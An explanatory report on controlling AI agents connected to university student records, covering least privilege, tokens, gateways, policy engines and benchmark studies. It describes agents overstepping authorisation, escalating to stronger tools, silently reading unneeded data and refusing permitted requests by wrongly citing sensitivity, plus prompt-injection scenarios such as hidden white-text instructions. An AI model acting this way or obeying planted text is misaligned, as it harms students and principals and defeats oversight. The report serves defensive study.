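# Limiting, logging and undoing what AI agents do to personal records in universities and similar organisations

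## What does an AI agent do with a university's records, and what harm can it cause?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, without a person directing each step. It is built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Universities have begun to connect agents to the databases that hold enrolments, grades, fees and staff files. An agent that can read these records can expose them and, if it can also change them, can introduce errors faster than any clerk could. Four controls limit the harm: access that covers only the task, a complete log of the agent's actions, a way to stop it, and a way to undo what it did.

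Jisc's *An Agentic AI Primer* (2026), an introduction for British colleges and universities, uses "agent" only for tools that work towards a goal by repeatedly working out the next step, acting, and observing the result. This excludes chatbots that answer questions from a handbook and workflows with steps fixed in advance, though vendors sell both as agents.

The "act" part of the cycle consists of tool calls, each of which is a request from an agent to another system, such as to read a student's file or change an enrolment status. The model never accesses the database directly. It produces a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives the details, such as a student number and a new status. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the answer to the text from which the model produces its next step. So many of the controls are in this software because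 it can also refuse a call, record it or hold it until a person agrees. A weakness of this arrangement is that the office's instructions, a student's email and the database's answers all reach the model as text, with no firm barrier between instructions it should follow and material it should only read.

A system of record is the database an organisation treats as authoritative for a kind of fact. For enrolment, that is the student information system, which Ellucian, a company that sells such systems, describes as "the institutional system of record". If a department's spreadsheet and the student information system disagree about whether someone is a student, the university goes by the student information system.

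### How an agent reaches a record

An agent can reach a system of record through a programming interface, a fixed set of requests that the system accepts from other programs. The agent then has its own credential, and the IT department can choose which requests that credential allows. However, someone has to build the link, and until recently each AI application needed a separate link for each system.

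Connectors, which are ready-made adapters between AI applications and data sources, reduce that work. Many now follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic introduced. The software company SAS explains that before this standard, every tool had its own connector and security models varied between applications. A connector makes it easy to attach an agent to a student database, including parts of the database that nobody intended it to reach.

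The remaining route needs no project, only a member of staff who installs a browser with a built-in agent, logs in to the student system, and lets the agent read the screen and click. The University of Kansas' *AI Agents*, an advisory last updated in June 2026, warns that such agents share the user's login permissions and may send student records to outside companies. Jisc notes that most of these tools hand control back to the user at the login page and resume afterwards, so a person has at least chosen to log in. After that, the university's systems can rarely tell the agent's clicks from the employee's. The agent can also open everything the employee can, which for a registrar's clerk may include every student's file.

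An agent can also keep information after it loses access to the source. OpenAI's Dots are agents that keep working between conversations through connected applications. Disconnecting an application stops them from reading more of its data, but they retain what they have already taken in, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Introduces Dots, AI Agents that Continue Working Between User Conversations* (2026).

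### What universities use agents for in 2026

Universities report fairly modest use of AI. Kilgore (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Academic Operations*, surveyed members of the American registrars' association in September 2025 and heard from 167 institutions. Eleven percent used AI in academic operations such as scheduling and curriculum management, and another 11% were putting it in place. Among those 38 institutions, text generators (25) and chatbots (22) were more common than automated workflows (12). The following spring, Flaherty and Custer (2026), in *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers*, found that 40% of institutions used AI in administrative processes, up from 21% a year earlier, and that 35% of technology chiefs rated investment in agentic AI a high or essential priority. Only 130 of the 2,379 people they invited replied. Neither survey's headline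 figure separates agents that change student records from software that drafts an email or fills a timetable.

The University of Arizona's *How the U of A is Pioneering Agentic AI* is the most detailed institutional account. In a pilot that began in early 2025, an agent from the start-up Risely AI brought together the course platform, the enrolment data and the database of contacts with students for staff who coach online students. It identifies students whose grades are falling or who have a hold on their enrolment, and drafts a message for the coach to review and send. It can read all three systems but write only to the contacts database, so it cannot alter anyone's enrolment. The university reports a 32-fold rise in "outreach productivity", but is still collecting the retention figures that would show whether students benefited. Projects are under way for the registrar, the financial aid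 office and the bursar, which work much more directly with the records that decide a student's standing.

Elsewhere, institutions generally use separate tools for separate jobs, according to a literature review in *Agentic AI Ecosystems in Higher Education* (Sudarshan, Sisodia and colleagues, 2026). Jisc is setting up a pilot for up to ten British institutions that includes an assistant staff can use to query student records in plain language. *AI Agents in Higher Education* (EdTech Magazine, 2025) describes assistants at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, that answer requests and are "a long way" from acting alone.

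Suppliers promise much more. In April, Ellucian (2026) launched a student system with agents that automate work across departments. The system draws on a catalogue of nearly 10,000 university workflows, but that figure is not a count of jobs that agents now do. ListEdTech's *The Future of HigherEd* (2026) summarises presentations at the company's conference, which described staff resolving holds and processing changes through conversation, with efficiency gains that would depend on each institution's data and readiness. TondroAI (2026) advertises 20 live AI uses in registrars' offices, including processing transcripts and evaluating transfer credit. A white paper for another supplier, Campus Technology's *From Calls to Clicks* (2026), reports that the University of Houston's assistant had more than 9,000 conversations in a semester and an 82% resolution rate, but a tool can resolve a question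 without changing a record. In Government Technology's *AI Agents in Education*, even an executive at Oracle, which also sells student systems, said that "we are in the earliest days" and advised scepticism about any claim of pervasive use.

Staff also use AI tools outside official projects. In EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education* (2026), a survey of 1,960 employees, 56% had done work with AI tools that their institution did not provide, and 33% had used AI to automate repetitive tasks. Most of this is probably drafting and summarising, but the University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* gives a second-hand account of a browser agent that logged into a course platform and started grading without being asked. Some universities have responded by banning agentic browsers. Mid Sweden University's *Agentic AI browsers ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, and Dia are not permitted* (2026)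 extends its ban to private devices on the university network. According to the software vendor ManageEngine, Michigan State University turns off outside connectors in its ChatGPT workspace by default and reviews exceptions one by one.

### A withdrawal, step by step

At a hypothetical university with 30,000 students, about 1,500 withdraw in a year. The registrar, the office that keeps student records, uses an agent to handle withdrawal requests. The registrar is the agent's principal, meaning the person or office on whose authority it acts. The agent makes five tool calls for each request.

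| Step | What the agent does | System | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the student's request | Registrar's mailbox | Read |
| 2 | Checks the student's current enrolment | Student information system | Read |
| 3 | Sets the status to "withdrawn" from a given date | Student information system | Change |
| 4 | Triggers a recalculation of fees from that date | Finance system | Change |
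| 5 | Writes to the student to confirm | Email | Send |

Errors accumulate along such a chain, as Nate Ober of Amazon Web Services points out in Government Technology. If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), which leaves roughly 144 students a year with an error in their withdrawal. Independence is a simplification, because in practice a mistake at step 1 tends to carry through to the later steps, which then correctly execute the wrong action.

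Suppose a student writes, "I want to withdraw from statistics this term," and the agent withdraws the student from the university. The database accepts the change because leaving the university is a valid transaction. The fees are adjusted, the letter is sent, and no system shows an error. McConahay (2026), in *Why Interoperability Still Matters in the Age of Agentic AI*, written for the registrars' association, calls such outcomes "technically executed but factually wrong" and warns that they may stay hidden until they have done significant damage. McConahay worries most about agents working from incomplete records. For example, the student may have phoned an adviser the next day to cancel the request, and the adviser may have recorded the call in a system the agent cannot access.

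The opposite fault is to read too much. The student mentions an illness, and the agent opens the disability file and a folder of medical letters, although the withdrawal needs neither. *Responsible Agentic AI*, Stanford University's guide for its staff and students, lists pulling in an entire folder when one file would do as a way agents expose data. The letters are now part of the text the model works from, and they may pass to an outside supplier, remain in its logs, or appear in the confirmation email. Later tests have measured how often agents over-read. The remedy is least privilege, the rule that a program or person holds only the access its task needs, which long predates AI agents. Here the agent would have access to the request and the enrolment entry, but no medical records.

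Least privilege can make an agent's work worse, as McConahay's concern about incomplete records suggests. In *Minimizing Data Exposure in Higher Education LLM Applications*, a study of AI advice to students, fetching data through a connector instead of using the traditional approach cut the average leakage score from 30 to about 10, but the quality of the advice fell from about 5.0 to 3.1. The loss of quality varied by task, and tasks that needed little data still got good answers. A withdrawal is probably one of those tasks, since the facts needed for it fit on one screen.

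Someone outside the office can cause an agent to do harm through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, a request might arrive with an attachment containing an instruction, in white type on a white page, to send another student's address and transcript to an outside account. A clerk would not see this line, but the agent reads it and may act on it. *AI on autopilot*, from the University of Toronto's security office, describes a similar scenario in which hidden instructions on a website lead a staff member's browser agent to search university systems for sensitive documents. Jisc sees models becoming more resistant but finds "no clear resolution". A registrar's agent is especially exposed because its job is to open messages from anyone. What an attacker can get depends on what the agent can reach,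 so least privilege (giving the agent only the access it needs) helps even when the model follows the hidden instruction.

An agent can also repeat one mistake across thousands of records. Suppose that at the start of term the office gives it a spreadsheet of 3,000 returning students, with a column marking those who have left, and the agent takes a blank cell to mean "left". It could finish the whole list before the first complaint came in, while a clerk working by hand would still be near the top. Stanford University describes almost exactly this error, a misread spreadsheet followed by incorrect updates, and recommends starting with small batches.

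The supplier Ellucian promotes its AI as "deterministic", which McConahay explains as following predefined rules, so the same input always gives the same output. That makes behaviour easier to test beforehand and brings the product closer to what Jisc would call a workflow. But it doesn't correct a wrong rule. If the rule for blank cells is bad, a deterministic system will apply it to all 3,000 students.

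### Harm to the record and harm to the student

These failures do different kinds of damage. Over-reading harms confidentiality because someone or something has seen what it should not have. It changes no entry in the database, so there is nothing to correct, and a university that looks only for wrong entries will miss it. The misread request and the misread spreadsheet harm accuracy. Prompt injection can cause either kind of harm, depending on the planted instructions. An agent can also destroy records, and agents at software companies have deleted whole databases.

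A wrong record harms the person when somebody relies on it. The finance office sends a bill, the aid office stops a payment, and the examinations office removes a name from a seating list. Each office acts correctly on what the system of record shows, and by then the wrong withdrawal may have spread to systems the registrar does not run. The size of the harm depends little on the size of the error. In Government Technology, Ober asks, "What's the cost of being wrong 10 percent of the time?", and accepts the risk when the result is a slightly worse course suggestion, but not when it is a wrong amount of financial aid. The harm can also remain after the record is corrected, since a student whose enrolment is restored on Friday has still missed Wednesday's exam.

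### Four questions for the registrar

Arizona's pilot limits what the agent can reach by giving it write access to only one system out of three. The withdrawal agent cannot be restricted as tightly, because its job is to change enrolment, but a university could let it change a single field without letting it open medical letters.

If the agent reads the disability file and changes nothing, only a log that covers reading as well as writing will show it. A complete log also lets the registrar list every student whose blank cell the agent recorded as a withdrawal, instead of waiting for 3,000 people to notice.

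The University of Kansas tells staff to watch agents closely and stop them at once if they begin making unintended changes. It acknowledges in the same advisory that an agent often carries out a mistake "before you can intervene". Someone watching a screen may catch a strange letter, but has little chance of stopping a batch job in time. Halting an agent therefore has to cut off its access as well as stop it from writing more text.

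Some effects of an error remain after the record is repaired. The registrar can reset a student's enrolment status in a minute, but if a letter saying that the student has left the university is already in their inbox, the office can only send another letter.

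## How often do agents read or change more than their task needs?

In controlled tests, agents opened data their task did not need in between none and about half of cases. The rate depends on the model, the layout of the data, the user's message and the agent's instructions. For these tests, researchers build an artificial workplace, decide in advance what each task requires, and count what the agent opens or does beyond that. The records are synthetic, and most of the workplaces are hospitals and offices rather than universities.

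### Identifiers that never reach the answer

An agent can open a record without mentioning it in its reply, so a university that checks only the replies will not notice. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) measured this "silent access" in medical agents. They created 100 synthetic patients and gave each one invented identity data, such as a name, date of birth and social security number. If one of these invented values appears in an answer, the agent must have opened that patient's identity data.

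The agent had three tools. Two returned clinical information and laboratory results without identifiers, and the third, the identity tool, returned only identifiers, ten kinds at a time. Five of the nine tasks, such as checking for drug interactions, needed only the clinical tools. The other four, such as looking up a patient's record number, needed the identifiers. In each trial the model chose its tools and then wrote an answer from what they returned. A trial counted as a silent access if the model called the identity tool without needing it and no marker appeared in the answer.

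The researchers ran 374,000 trials on five models, varying the standing instructions and the user's message. The instructions came in four versions: an order to gather all available data, no rule about identifiers, one sentence limiting them to what was strictly necessary, and a full institutional policy. The user's message was either a plain request or one of six variants meant to draw out more data, for example by claiming urgency, seniority or prior approval. The table covers the tasks that needed no identifiers and leaves out trials with the order to gather all data.

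| Model | Unneeded look-ups (% of trials) | Silent accesses (% of trials) | Silent accesses under the full policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4 | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These averages probably overstate what happens in ordinary use, because six of the seven kinds of message put pressure on the model. The three models at the top of the table called the identity tool in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials when the user simply asked, but in 43% to 76% when the user falsely claimed that every tool call had approval. Under the full policy, all the remaining silent accesses followed messages that told the model to ignore its rules or falsely claimed approval.

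Under the full policy, 48% to 93% of these three models' unneeded look-ups left no marker in the answer, so someone reading only the answers would have missed them. The true share may be a little lower, because the search for exact strings could have missed paraphrases. The extra reading had no clear benefit. Answers scored about the same for completeness with and without it, although the two models that graded them agreed only loosely.

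Claude Opus 4.8 made no unnecessary look-ups, even when instructed to gather everything. GPT-5.5 made them in 20.9% of trials with that instruction, in 0.5% with no rule, and in none with the two strictest rules. Lee and colleagues ran these two models only once, with a single wording of each message, but used five wordings for the other three models, so there is less evidence for the zero rates. Still, the choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the wording of the rules.

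### Over-reading when nobody pushes

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents read more than they need when no hostile user or planted instruction pushes them to. Its benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, has 1,182 cases in 16 fields of work, including education. In every case the agent could finish the task without opening anything extra. The cases cover seven kinds of over-reading, and the right-hand column applies each to a registrar's office.

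| What the agent opens | Cases | Equivalent in a registrar's office |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated file with an ordinary name | 217 | The staff rota stored beside a student's request |
| An unrelated file with a sensitive name | 158 | A list of system passwords in the same folder |
| The same document in another format | 145 | The spreadsheet behind a summary report |
| Records from outside the period | 138 | Every past term, to check this term's enrolment |
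| More fields than the task needs | 218 | The whole student record, to check one status |
| A source with a confidentiality warning | 163 | A disability assessment whose name warns readers off |
| Evidence for a sensitive inference | 143 | Itemised payments that suggest an illness |

All ten models over-read, at rates from 6.8% of cases for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, to 52% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Models that completed more tasks tended to over-read more. Llama 3.2 3B completed 54% of its tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 86%. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between completion and over-reading was 0.82, where 1 would mean identical orderings. The weaker models' lower rates are not just a result of unfinished tasks, since counting only completed tasks changes each rate by about three percentage points at most. Still, a capable model need not over-read as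 often as Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks and over-read in 21% of cases.

In one case, set in a university's academic records system, the agent's task was to retrieve a student's probation report, a prepared Word document, for a committee. Claude Sonnet 4 also opened the raw records behind the report, found that the student had ADHD and took no medication for it, and included this in its answer. A reader of that answer could have caught the mistake, but depending on the model, the main answer left out the protected information in 64% to 92% of the cases in which the agent had acquired it. The information still remained in the text the model was working from. When the researchers asked a pointed follow-up question, Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed a protected fact in 88% of the cases in which it had read more than the task needed.

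All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models behave, but two papers from 2026 still report the problem. *OverAct* (October 2026), a benchmark, compares the tools an agent calls with the smallest set its task requires. In more than 90,000 runs with seven models, unneeded access to private data was widespread. *FORTIS* (2026) reports that, under ordinary conditions, agents across model families and fields of work use more privileges than they need.

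A plain request led to over-reading in about 1% of the medical trials and in up to half of the PrivacyPeek cases. Newer models probably explain part of the difference, but the layout of the data may matter as much. In the medical study, the identifiers sat behind a separate tool whose description marked it as restricted, so the model had to call that tool to reach them. In PrivacyPeek, the extra data were often in the next file or in other fields of the same record. A student information system that returns a full record for every query looks more like PrivacyPeek.

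### Doing more than the principal allowed

Agents also take actions that nobody asked for. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and finds that it has already deleted some promotional ones.

This team (not PrivacyPeek's) collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and built 286 tasks from them. For each task, they recorded the instruction, what counted as completing it, and which actions the principal had not authorised. The test environment did not block those actions, so the results measure how well agents avoided them without outside controls. The team tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, the software that turns a model into an agent. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates for individual set-ups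 ranging from 10.5% to 26.6%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. That seems too strong, because every task is based on a case in which an agent overstepped and includes something that encourages overstepping. Ordinary tasks presumably include fewer such features. But the judges looked only for the actions listed for each task, so they did not count other oversteps.

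Some of the comparisons are more useful than the overall rate:

- Among completed runs, 19.1% included an unauthorised action, so a finished task is no sign that the agent stayed within its authority. Unlike in PrivacyPeek, completion and overstepping showed no correlation, but three of the four models completed about 95% of tasks, which left little variation to correlate.
- More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high effort).
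- In matched tasks, ordinary pressures misled agents more often than malicious text did, at 23.5% against 17.6%. Ordinary pressures include a vague instruction, an old instruction that no longer applies, and a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden one. Any registrar's office has plenty of these.
- Agents that consulted the principal before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't show that asking caused the restraint. The simulated principal was also always available and knew exactly what it had authorised.

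Agents also sometimes ask too late. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked a question, it first asked only after its first unauthorised action.

An agent doesn't always behave the same way when it repeats a task. The team ran 30 of the tasks three times in every set-up. Agents finished the task without overstepping in 75.7% of single runs, but only 63.6% of the agent-and-task combinations did so in all three. A few clean trial runs would therefore be weak evidence that the withdrawal agent, which handles about 1,500 requests a year, won't overstep.

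Agents also overstep by using a more powerful tool than the task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that many widely used models do this, both as a first choice and after the weaker tool fails temporarily. In a registrar's office, for example, an agent might switch to an administrator's tool that can edit any record after the student system times out once.

### The same request from two people

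Whether an action is allowed often depends on who asked for it. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 135 pairs of scenarios in a fictional consulting firm. The scenarios in a pair contain an identical request and differ in one fact. For example, one pair uses a memo with instructions to email a client's contact list to a colleague. The agent should comply if a verified member of staff wrote the memo and decline if an outsider did. In other pairs, the scenarios differ in which actions the session permits. A model passes a pair only if it gets both scenarios right, so a model that always complies or always refuses scores zero.

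| What the model and the software had | Both halves right (%) | Authorised requests completed (%) | Unauthorised requests declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about authority | 5.8 | 61.0 | 40.1 |
| Source labels and a list of permissions | 49.3 | 62.9 | 85.6 |
| The same, plus software that blocks every unauthorised action | 62.9 | 62.9 | 100 |

These figures are averages over ten models. In the top row, the two halves look identical to the model, so the 5.8% is due to chance. The condition is still realistic, because none of the four related open-source agent programs the team examined gives the model a list of what the user may do. The bottom row is calculated from the same runs and assumes a perfect block.

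Information about authority made the models much better at declining unauthorised requests, but hardly any better at carrying out authorised ones. In every condition, 37% to 39% of authorised requests failed. Siu and colleagues had a model classify 500 of these failures. In 22%, the agent objected that the data were sensitive, for instance because they were personnel data, and in 12% it claimed to lack a permission that it had. The remaining failures were due to confusion or other reasons, or had no clear cause. The test software caused some failures by cutting runs off, so the totals overstate how often agents refused.

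Different models made different mistakes. Given full information, GPT-5.4 declined nearly every unauthorised request but completed only a third of the authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but declined only 32% of unauthorised ones. Models more often acted on neither request in a pair when the requests involved personnel, finance or board material than when they involved sending data outside the firm. Grades, fees and staff files are the same sort of material, so a university could expect both kinds of error in its most routine work.

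### What written instructions achieve

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent what it may not open. In these studies, such rules usually reduced over-reading, but they brought the rate to zero only for GPT-5.5. In PrivacyPeek, a rule listing the protected categories of data cut over-reading from 21% to 12% of cases for GPT-5.1, and from 48% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All five models given the rule still over-read at more than half their original rate.

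*ToolMinimize* (2026) looked at the data agents put into their tool calls, which matters when the tool belongs to an outside supplier. Across 20 tasks, 81% to 88% of calls contained at least one sensitive item the call did not need. With a privacy instruction, GPT-4o, now an old model, had the lowest rate, which was still over a third.

Warnings attached to the data are even less effective. In 44 PrivacyPeek cases, the sensitive text carried a confidentiality notice. Seven of the ten models acquired or disclosed protected information more often in these cases than in the others. An office cannot rely on such notices, though 44 cases are too few to show that they backfire.

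A model receives instructions as text, like everything else it reads, so other text can imitate or outweigh them. In SudoBench, agents acted on false claims of authority in documents in 25 of 300 attempts. Six models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false grants of permission.

Rules can also stop an agent from doing its job. Under the one-sentence rule, Claude Opus 4.8, which never over-read, skipped 15.4% of the look-ups its task required, or about 308 of 2,000. A registrar's agent with the same fault might fail to check a student number and be unable to tell apart two students with the same name. Evidence of this effect is mixed. In the SudoBench cases that depended on who wrote a document, adding a list of permissions lowered the completion rate for authorised requests from 58% to 50%. In the cases that depended on the permissions themselves, adding both the list and source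 labels raised the completion rate from 56% to 66%.

Lee and colleagues also tested a check that runs after the model decides to call a tool but before the call executes. They tested it on 5,188 calls to the identity tool that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the full policy. Of these, 1,356 were unneeded and 3,832 were needed.

| Who or what checks the call | Unneeded calls let through | Needed calls blocked |
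|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro itself | 12 (0.9%) | 48 (1.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 22 (0.6%) |
| A fixed rule for each type of task | 0 | 0 |

The fixed rule is bound to score perfectly because it uses the researchers' own labels of which tasks need identifiers. The two models also received the criterion behind those labels, so these are best-case figures. Still, the model that had proposed 1,356 unneeded calls rejected all but 12 when its only job was to judge whether each call was necessary. An office that knows the type of task in advance, as with withdrawals, can use a fixed rule without a second model.

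### How far invented workplaces support claims about universities

None of these percentages can be used as a forecast for a registrar's office. At the medical study's rate for plain requests, the withdrawal agent would make between 5 and 20 unneeded look-ups a year. At GPT-5.1's rate in PrivacyPeek, it would over-read in about 300 cases. Both rates come from careful experiments, but they differ because the researchers tested different models and set up the data and the opportunities to over-read differently.

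Comparisons carry over to new workplaces better than rates do. Siu and colleagues repeated their test in a fictional hospital with 45 new pairs. The share of pairs that models got right, given the relevant information, changed by 7 to 14 points, rising for some kinds of pair and falling for others. Information about authority still helped a great deal, and models still did nothing in either half of 35% to 42% of pairs. A university differs from both workplaces tested, but it also has staff with different roles and files that only some of them may open. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* includes 27 education tasks, in a category that covers student records and grading, but gives no separate rate for them.

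Real student systems differ from the test systems in ways that could raise or lower the rate. The medical study's tools answered every request, whereas a university's existing permissions would block some, which should lower the rate. But real records are messier. An adviser's note may mention a course change, a bereavement and a diagnosis in the same paragraph, and an agent that needs the course change can't avoid reading the rest. The tests were also short. The authorisation runs were limited to five minutes, while an agent in an office may work for months and accumulate old instructions and half-finished cases.

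In these studies, it was mostly the researchers who decided what a task needed. In the medical study, no clinician reviewed the labels. Registrars would probably disagree about some cases, such as whether a withdrawal needs the adviser's notes as well as the student's current enrolment. The notes may record that the student has changed their mind, and McConahay's warning about agents that work from incomplete records suggests that they are sometimes needed. A strict definition of need would count reading them as over-reading.

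A university could measure its own rate with the marker method. It would add synthetic students with unique invented details to a test copy of the student information system and run the agent on typical requests. It would then go through the log of the agent's reads and count the fields that the registrar has ruled unnecessary.

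## How can an agent's access be limited to its task?

Telling an agent which records to leave alone reduces unnecessary reading but rarely ends it. A limit enforced outside the model doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If the agent's credential gives access only to one student's enrolment entry, a request for the disability file fails, whatever led the model to make it. A credential's scope is the records, fields and operations it allows, and how long it allows them.

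### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing such limits. One is least privilege. Another is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The online guide *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* calls this rule the core of access control today. A third, fail-safe defaults, means a program has no access until a rule grants it.

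In one of their examples, an airline reservations clerk can make or cancel a booking for a passenger whose name the clerk can supply, but can't print the list of everyone on a flight, so a police request for that list has to go to a manager. A registrar could limit an agent in the same way. An agent that can open only the record whose number the office has supplied can't send an attacker the whole student list.

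*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a program that used its authority on behalf of the wrong person. A computing company let customers run its compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the company gave it permission to write to files in its own directory, which also held the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one customer named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had permission to write there, and its request to the operating system did not show that it was acting for the customer.

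Hardy points out that the code was correct until the company added the extra right. He preferred to use capabilities, tickets that each identify a file and authorise its use. The customer would have had to supply a ticket for the output file instead of its name, and a customer without access to the billing file would have had no ticket for it.

An agent that can change any student's enrolment and takes requests by email can be misused in the same way as the compiler, because it uses its own authority to act on a student number supplied in the email. Getting a student number is probably easier than guessing the name of a billing file, since many universities print it on the student card.

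### Whose authority does the agent use?

An agent in a clerk's browser uses the clerk's login, so it can open all 30,000 student files that the clerk can. Some offices instead give the agent its own account. This separates the agent's actions from the clerk's, but a shared account needs access to the records for every task the agent does for anyone. A student assistant who is allowed to see only timetables could ask the agent for someone's fees, and the agent would fetch them, which is the same mistake the compiler made.

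A safer arrangement gives the agent its own identity and, for each task, a token that names both the agent and its principal. A token is a piece of data that a program presents to a system instead of a password. OAuth, a widely used family of standards, governs how servers issue tokens, and its token exchange standard, RFC 8693 (2020), covers programs that act for someone else. For the withdrawal agent, the exchange would go like this:

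1. The agent proves its own identity to the university's token server.
2. It presents a token that represents the registrar, its principal.
3. The server checks both and decides what this agent may do for the registrar in this case.
4. The server issues a new token for use at the student information system. One entry, the subject, names the registrar, and another, the actor, names the agent.

The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the registrar. The student information system then can't distinguish the agent from the registrar, just as with a borrowed login, so a university should require tokens that name both.

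Under RFC 8693, the server decides how narrow the token is. The token's scope entry is a list of labels, typically broad ones such as "change enrolments". A later standard, RFC 9396 (2023), lets a program request access as specific as one operation on one record. Row-level limits restrict whose records the agent can open, and field-level limits restrict which parts of a record it can see. A student information system that returns the whole file for every query can't apply field-level limits by itself. The university would need a gateway, a program in front of the system that checks each request and removes the fields the token doesn't cover before the answer reaches the model.

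### One withdrawal, checked eight ways

Suppose student 20417 asks to leave the university on 3 March. The gateway can check eight things before it lets the agent change the student's status.

| Check | What the withdrawal agent may do | What the check stops |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | This agent acts for the registrar | Another department's chatbot makes the call |
| Role | Handle withdrawals | Enter grades or admit applicants |
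| Purpose | Work on an open withdrawal case | Look up a student who has no case |
| Record | Open student 20417 | Open any of the other 29,999 students |
| Field | See name, programme, status and leaving date | See grades, disability file or medical letters |
| Operation | Read these four fields, change the last two | Delete the entry or export a list |
| Argument values | Set "withdrawn" and a date in this term | Set "graduated" or a date last year |
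| Expiry | Act within ten minutes | Make another change next week |

The purpose check is the weakest of these, because software can't observe why a model makes a call. It can only confirm that somebody has opened a withdrawal case for that student.

The limits must also come from a trustworthy source. If the model reads a student number in an email and the token server builds the scope from it, whoever wrote the email decides whose record the agent opens. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls such designs circular and argues that no part of an access policy should come from a model's output, even indirectly. The university could instead ask students to log in and submit a form. Ordinary software would then copy the student number from the login session into the token request, so the model would never choose it.

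The agent's effective rights are the intersection of three sets: what the principal may do (P), what the agent may do (A) and what the task needs (T).

E = P ∩ A ∩ T

Each operation on one field of one student's file can be counted as one right. If 30,000 students each have a file with 200 fields, a registrar or clerk who can read and change everything has 30,000 × 200 × 2 = 12 million rights, and so does an agent that uses the clerk's login. Under its own identity, the agent may read four fields and change two of them for any student, which makes 180,000 rights. The task requires those six rights for student 20417 only. The clerk and the agent both have all six, so the token grants six.

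All three sets are needed because any of them can be the narrowest. If the student also asks for a refund, the task needs access to the fee balance, but the agent has no right to change it, so a person has to handle the refund. If the university moves medical students' records to another office, the registrar loses its rights over them, and tokens issued in the registrar's name from then on do not carry those rights.

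The time limit also reduces the agent's access. With ten minutes for each of 1,500 withdrawals, the agent has access to some student's entry for about 250 hours a year, less than 3% of the time. The registrar can also cancel a token early if something goes wrong. But a short time limit doesn't restrict how often an agent uses its access. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe agents that retry a step or resume after a crash and so carry out one approved action several times, each time with a fresh single-use token. They cite a remedy in which the issuing server counts how often the agent has used each approval.

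None of the eight checks would protect the student who wanted to drop statistics but was withdrawn from the university by the agent, because the call concerns the right student, the right field and a permitted value. Sharma and Grossman (2026) likewise acknowledge in *AC4A* that their system can keep an agent within its permissions but can't ensure that it takes the correct action. A form with separate boxes for leaving a course and leaving the university would help more, because the gateway could then compare the agent's call with the box the student ticked.

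### Software that checks each call

A university can't assume that its agent software makes these checks. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments. All three let a developer choose which tools the agent has, but by default none checks the values the model supplies against a policy before a call runs. They may check that an account number has the right form, but not whether the agent is allowed to use that account. In a demonstration with an invented merchant, LangChain's default code carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account.

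The finding applies to defaults, and developers can add the missing check themselves. One independent researcher carried out the audit and did not examine any private code on Stripe's servers. Still, a registrar's tool built in the default way would accept any valid student number. The risk also depends on the model, and a university may well pick a cheaper one for routine work. In a companion test with planted instructions, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models.

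A written rule such as "Never open medical letters" needs to be backed by code that blocks the agent from opening them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of instruction files, the standing text that developers give to agents, in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software.

A policy engine sits between the model and its tools, checks each call against a set of rules, and allows or blocks it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about tools and their argument values. If the task is to withdraw student 20417, for example, a rule would allow the tool that sets a status only for that student and only if the new status is "withdrawn". Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an error message, so the agent can try a permitted route.

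Progent can also use a language model to write the rules from the user's request and revise them as the agent gathers information. This reintroduces some of the risk, since planted text could cause that model to loosen the rules. So a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old and new rules. The new rules take effect at once unless they allow any call the old rules did not, in which case somebody has to approve them.

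Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent, and the agent still completed about as many ordinary tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

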